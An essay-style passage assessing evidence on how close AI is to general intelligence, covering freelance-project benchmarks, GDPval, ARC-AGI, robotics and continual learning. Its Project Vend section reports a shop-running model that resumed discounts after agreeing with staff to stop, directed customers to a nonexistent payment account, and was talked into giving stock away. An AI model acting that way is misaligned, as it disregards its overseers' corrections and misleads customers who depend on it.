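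These stories are a biased sample, because an item that stays on a list of things AI can't do for ten years doesn't make the news. The dates that AI researchers predicted for milestones in 2016 give a fairer picture, and six years later they looked about right. AI doesn't always gain abilities earlier than expected. Still, a skeptic who relies on an item needs to give a reason it is hard, beyond the fact that AI can't do it yet.

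### The monkey and the moon

Dreyfus's *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) makes a better argument than his remark about chess. In it, he criticized AI researchers for treating every working program as a first step toward human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The monkey does get higher, but it can't reach the moon by climbing.

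Dreyfus had seen this happen with SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970 that could discuss and move toy blocks in a simulated world. It seemed to understand English because its world contained almost nothing except blocks, and researchers could not extend the method to ordinary life.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell developed the point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She names four mistakes that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon:

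- They assume that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuous scale.
- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines.
- They describe programs with words such as "read" and "understand", and then credit the programs with everything those words imply in a person.
- They assume that intelligence is entirely in the brain and owes nothing to having a body.

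The second mistake she describes is the most useful one for judging AI in 2026. It is to expect that AI able to prove research-level theorems will soon plan weddings, because most people find planning a wedding much easier. Theorems have exact rules and a computer can check a proof, whereas a wedding depends on the moods and promises of a hundred people.

The comparison with the monkey is weaker now than it was in SHRDLU's time. Researchers could not extend SHRDLU from toy blocks to law or medicine, but today a single model works on mathematics, contracts and software, and developers improve it at all of them with much the same methods. Dreyfus's argument still shows that success at some tasks, however impressive, can't by itself establish that the remaining ones will soon be solved. But it gives no reason to think that a particular first step will fail, and some first steps have succeeded,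 as when the Wright brothers' gliders led to powered flight.

### Ten steps at 95%

The hardest part of a job limits how far it can be automated. Suppose that closing a company's books takes ten steps and that AI gets each step right 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the result and mistakes at different steps are independent, AI closes the books correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), which is too unreliable for a client to accept from an accountant.

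| Reliability at each step | Whole job, 10 steps | Whole job, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Errors add up over the steps of a job, which explains how AI can do well on tests of single tasks and still be unable to do the job. But the job may not be safe for long, because a small improvement at each step can greatly improve the overall result. If a job has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate at each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the job from about 8% to about 61%.

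The calculation is too pessimistic if AI can find and repair its own mistakes. If a check after each step catches and fixes four mistakes out of five, the error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. Accountants use such checks when they compare two ledgers and investigate any disagreement. The calculation is also too pessimistic when mistakes come in clusters. If AI misunderstands one client in twenty and gets every step wrong for that client, but makes no other mistakes, each step is 95% reliable and so is the whole job. The 60% figure is most realistic when nobody notices the mistakes in time or when they can't be undone, as with money sent to a fraudster.

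### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on entire projects that clients might pay for. The team recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work. They discarded more than half of the 550 projects they collected and added some from elsewhere. The final 240 projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A typical one took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

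For each project, the AI gets the client's written brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in October 2025, the best AI system passed 2.5% of its projects. The common problems among failed projects were poor, often childish quality (46%), incomplete work (36%), and faults such as corrupt or empty files (18%). By mid-2026, the best score was 15.8%.

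| Model | Projects passed | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch (Manus) | 2.5% | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 |

The odds of passing rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months, from 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5. Another sevenfold rise over the next eight months would bring the score to about 58% in early 2027, and a third would bring it to about 91% by that autumn. But the models were not the only cause of the gain. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the later models also had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticized the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. Because the two results came from different budgets, they are a weak basis for predicting any date.

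Cost is also a problem. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 limit on every project, each accepted one would have cost about $950, compared with the freelancers' average price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but sorting the good projects from the failures would add to it. The pass rate alone therefore understates how hard it is to meet a definition of AGI that includes a price limit.

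The test is harder than ordinary work because even a second freelancer with the same brief would not always match the first one's work. Human level is therefore probably well below 100%. But the test is also easier in one respect, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring or much of what an accountant does in a month, and projects whose results take months to judge.

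The center also looked for the link between a project's length and models' success that METR's time horizons assume, and found none. Models did about as well on projects that take people days as on those that take hours. They finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not test a real-time game by playing it, which a professional does quickly. For this mixture of work, the kind of task matters more than its length, so a time horizon of a week in software is little guide to how well models can do accounting.

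### 85% on one test and 6% on another

AI systems do far better on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of office work. Its 1,320 tasks, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet, come from 44 mostly digital occupations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. In September 2025 the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% in April 2026.

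The same model, GPT-5.5, passed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. Both results can be right because the two sets of tasks differ. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the materials the worker needs, and the product is usually a document. The freelance projects more often require AI to operate design or video software and keep many files consistent with one another. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that did not match it. An accountant's job includes both kinds of work, but the GDPval figure covers only the part that someone has already turned into a clear assignment.

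The difference matters for OpenAI's claim to have reached AGI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that it has, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own measure of such work. *GDPval-AA v2.1*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks newer models on a version of GDPval, with Claude Opus 5.5 first. That ranking compares models with one another, so it can't show how often they beat professionals.

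### Running a shop

Both tests end when the AI submits its work, whereas a business keeps running and early mistakes have consequences later. In Project Vend, a trial in spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, wrote to suppliers and dealt with customers over chat, while people from the start-up Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. When an employee questioned its discounts to nearly everyone, it agreed to stop offering them but resumed within days.

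In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the shop and it stopped losing money in most weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to better tools and simple procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The model was still easily led. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance until someone told it that American law forbids such contracts. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, who had their own version of the shop, talked the model into giving away its stock, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

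Staff and journalists who enjoy tricking a chatbot are unusual customers. Andon Labs has a simulation without such pranks, in which models run a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The models were making money and improving quickly, but they were far from running the business well.

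### Language models and robots

The definition of AGI excludes the accountant's warehouse visit, but HLMI and the full automation of labor include it. General-purpose language models can already direct robots in some physical tasks.

How well language models operate robots depends heavily on what they have to control. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks, such as navigating and handling objects, when they sent commands to a separate controller that could already move the robot. This is a small example of what Drexler had in mind, since neither part could do the job alone. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the MIT website, adds that the models are slow between commands and less reliable than established robotic systems, though it predicts that both problems will be solved.

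A robot in a warehouse would need to be very reliable, because it might count thousands of boxes and must not drop any. But these models learned mainly from text, pictures and computer tasks, so their ability to direct a robot at all is evidence against calling them narrow.

### What ARC-AGI measures

The software engineer François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark to separate intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a high score on a task shows little about a system's intelligence, because developers can produce skill with enough training data. A chess program may play superbly but be unable to learn anything else. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns a small amount of experience into a new skill.

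Each of Chollet's first puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a new rule that relies only on basic ideas such as objects and counting. As AI systems got better at solving them, Chollet and his colleagues made harder versions.

| Version | What it adds | Early score | Best score by September 2026 |
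|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | Under 5% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games whose rules and goals the player must discover | Under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% |

The first version of ARC-AGI remained difficult for AI systems for about five years, the second for little more than one, and the third for about six months. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed at the third version's games in spring 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that one common failure was understanding what a single move did but drawing the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

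GPT-6 Astra largely overcame this problem. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it invented its own shorthand to record the rules of each game and plan its moves. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI even after AI learned to win.

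Astra's two scores come from different ways of running it. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its earlier private reasoning, as it does in OpenAI's own products. At the "low" effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, a much wider gap. A tester who used only the first method at low effort would have concluded that Astra could barely play.

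Chollet has never treated a high score as proof of AGI. After an OpenAI model did well on the first version in 2024, he wrote that people would know AGI had arrived when they could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize likewise does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike real life. By Chollet's standard, the question stays open while people can still think of such tasks, and planning a party for twenty may be one.

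### Narrow or uneven

A model that proves theorems, writes software, fills in forms and directs a robot is better described as uneven than narrow. "Narrow" suited programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Researchers often call the newer pattern a jagged frontier, a term from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work than those without AI. On another task that looked no harder, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

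If AI is uneven rather than narrow, it already does a large part of mental work to some standard, and AGI depends on the few abilities that are furthest behind. Those could all improve within two years, or one of them could take thirty. An average score across many tests can't distinguish these cases, because it can rise for years while the weakest ability stays the same. If AI were narrow, a long wait would be a natural guess, since nearly all mental work would still lie ahead of it.

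### The abilities that skeptics name now

Skeptics who give a specific argument usually point to the difficulty AI systems have with learning on the job. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, compared language models to saxophone students who each get one try. After each attempt, the teacher sends the student away and writes notes for the next one, who has never played. No student would ever learn this way, however good the notes became. Patel argued that language models are in the same position because they lose most of what they learn during one task before the next.

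AI companies have improved how models keep notes. Astra can keep its own notes through a long programming session and search everything that came before. It also scored 96% on finding details hidden in texts of up to a million tokens (word fragments), compared with 74% for its predecessor. It learned the ARC-AGI-3 games as it played them, but those games are short, while a new accountant keeps improving for years. The shop model went back to giving discounts even though it had a record of that mistake. None of these tests shows a model getting steadily better at one job over several months, so Patel's objection still holds, though it is weaker than it was.

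The evidence on long projects is more favorable to AI. On software tasks, its time horizon has reached about a working week, and the freelance projects suggest that length alone is not the main obstacle. The projects that remain difficult depend on other people, such as Cotra's wedding for 100 guests. Researchers have few good tests of such projects, because the tests would need real clients and suppliers, and the results would differ every time.

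AI's judgment is weaker, and not only when it compares research proposals. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it until it agreed with them about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%, so people had rejected well over half of the work it accepted. The center blames poor computer skills as well as poor judgment. For example, noticing that the picture of the bathroom was fake required opening the 3D model and looking at it.

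If AI could reliably tell good work from bad, it would catch most of its own mistakes, which in the ten-step example raises success from 60% to 90%. It could also learn from tasks that no computer can score today, by scoring them itself. Skeptics who expect AGI to take decades can therefore make a stronger case by pointing to AI's poor judgment than by listing tasks it can't yet do. They would have good reason to reconsider if AI judges began to agree with human judges about work the AI had never seen.
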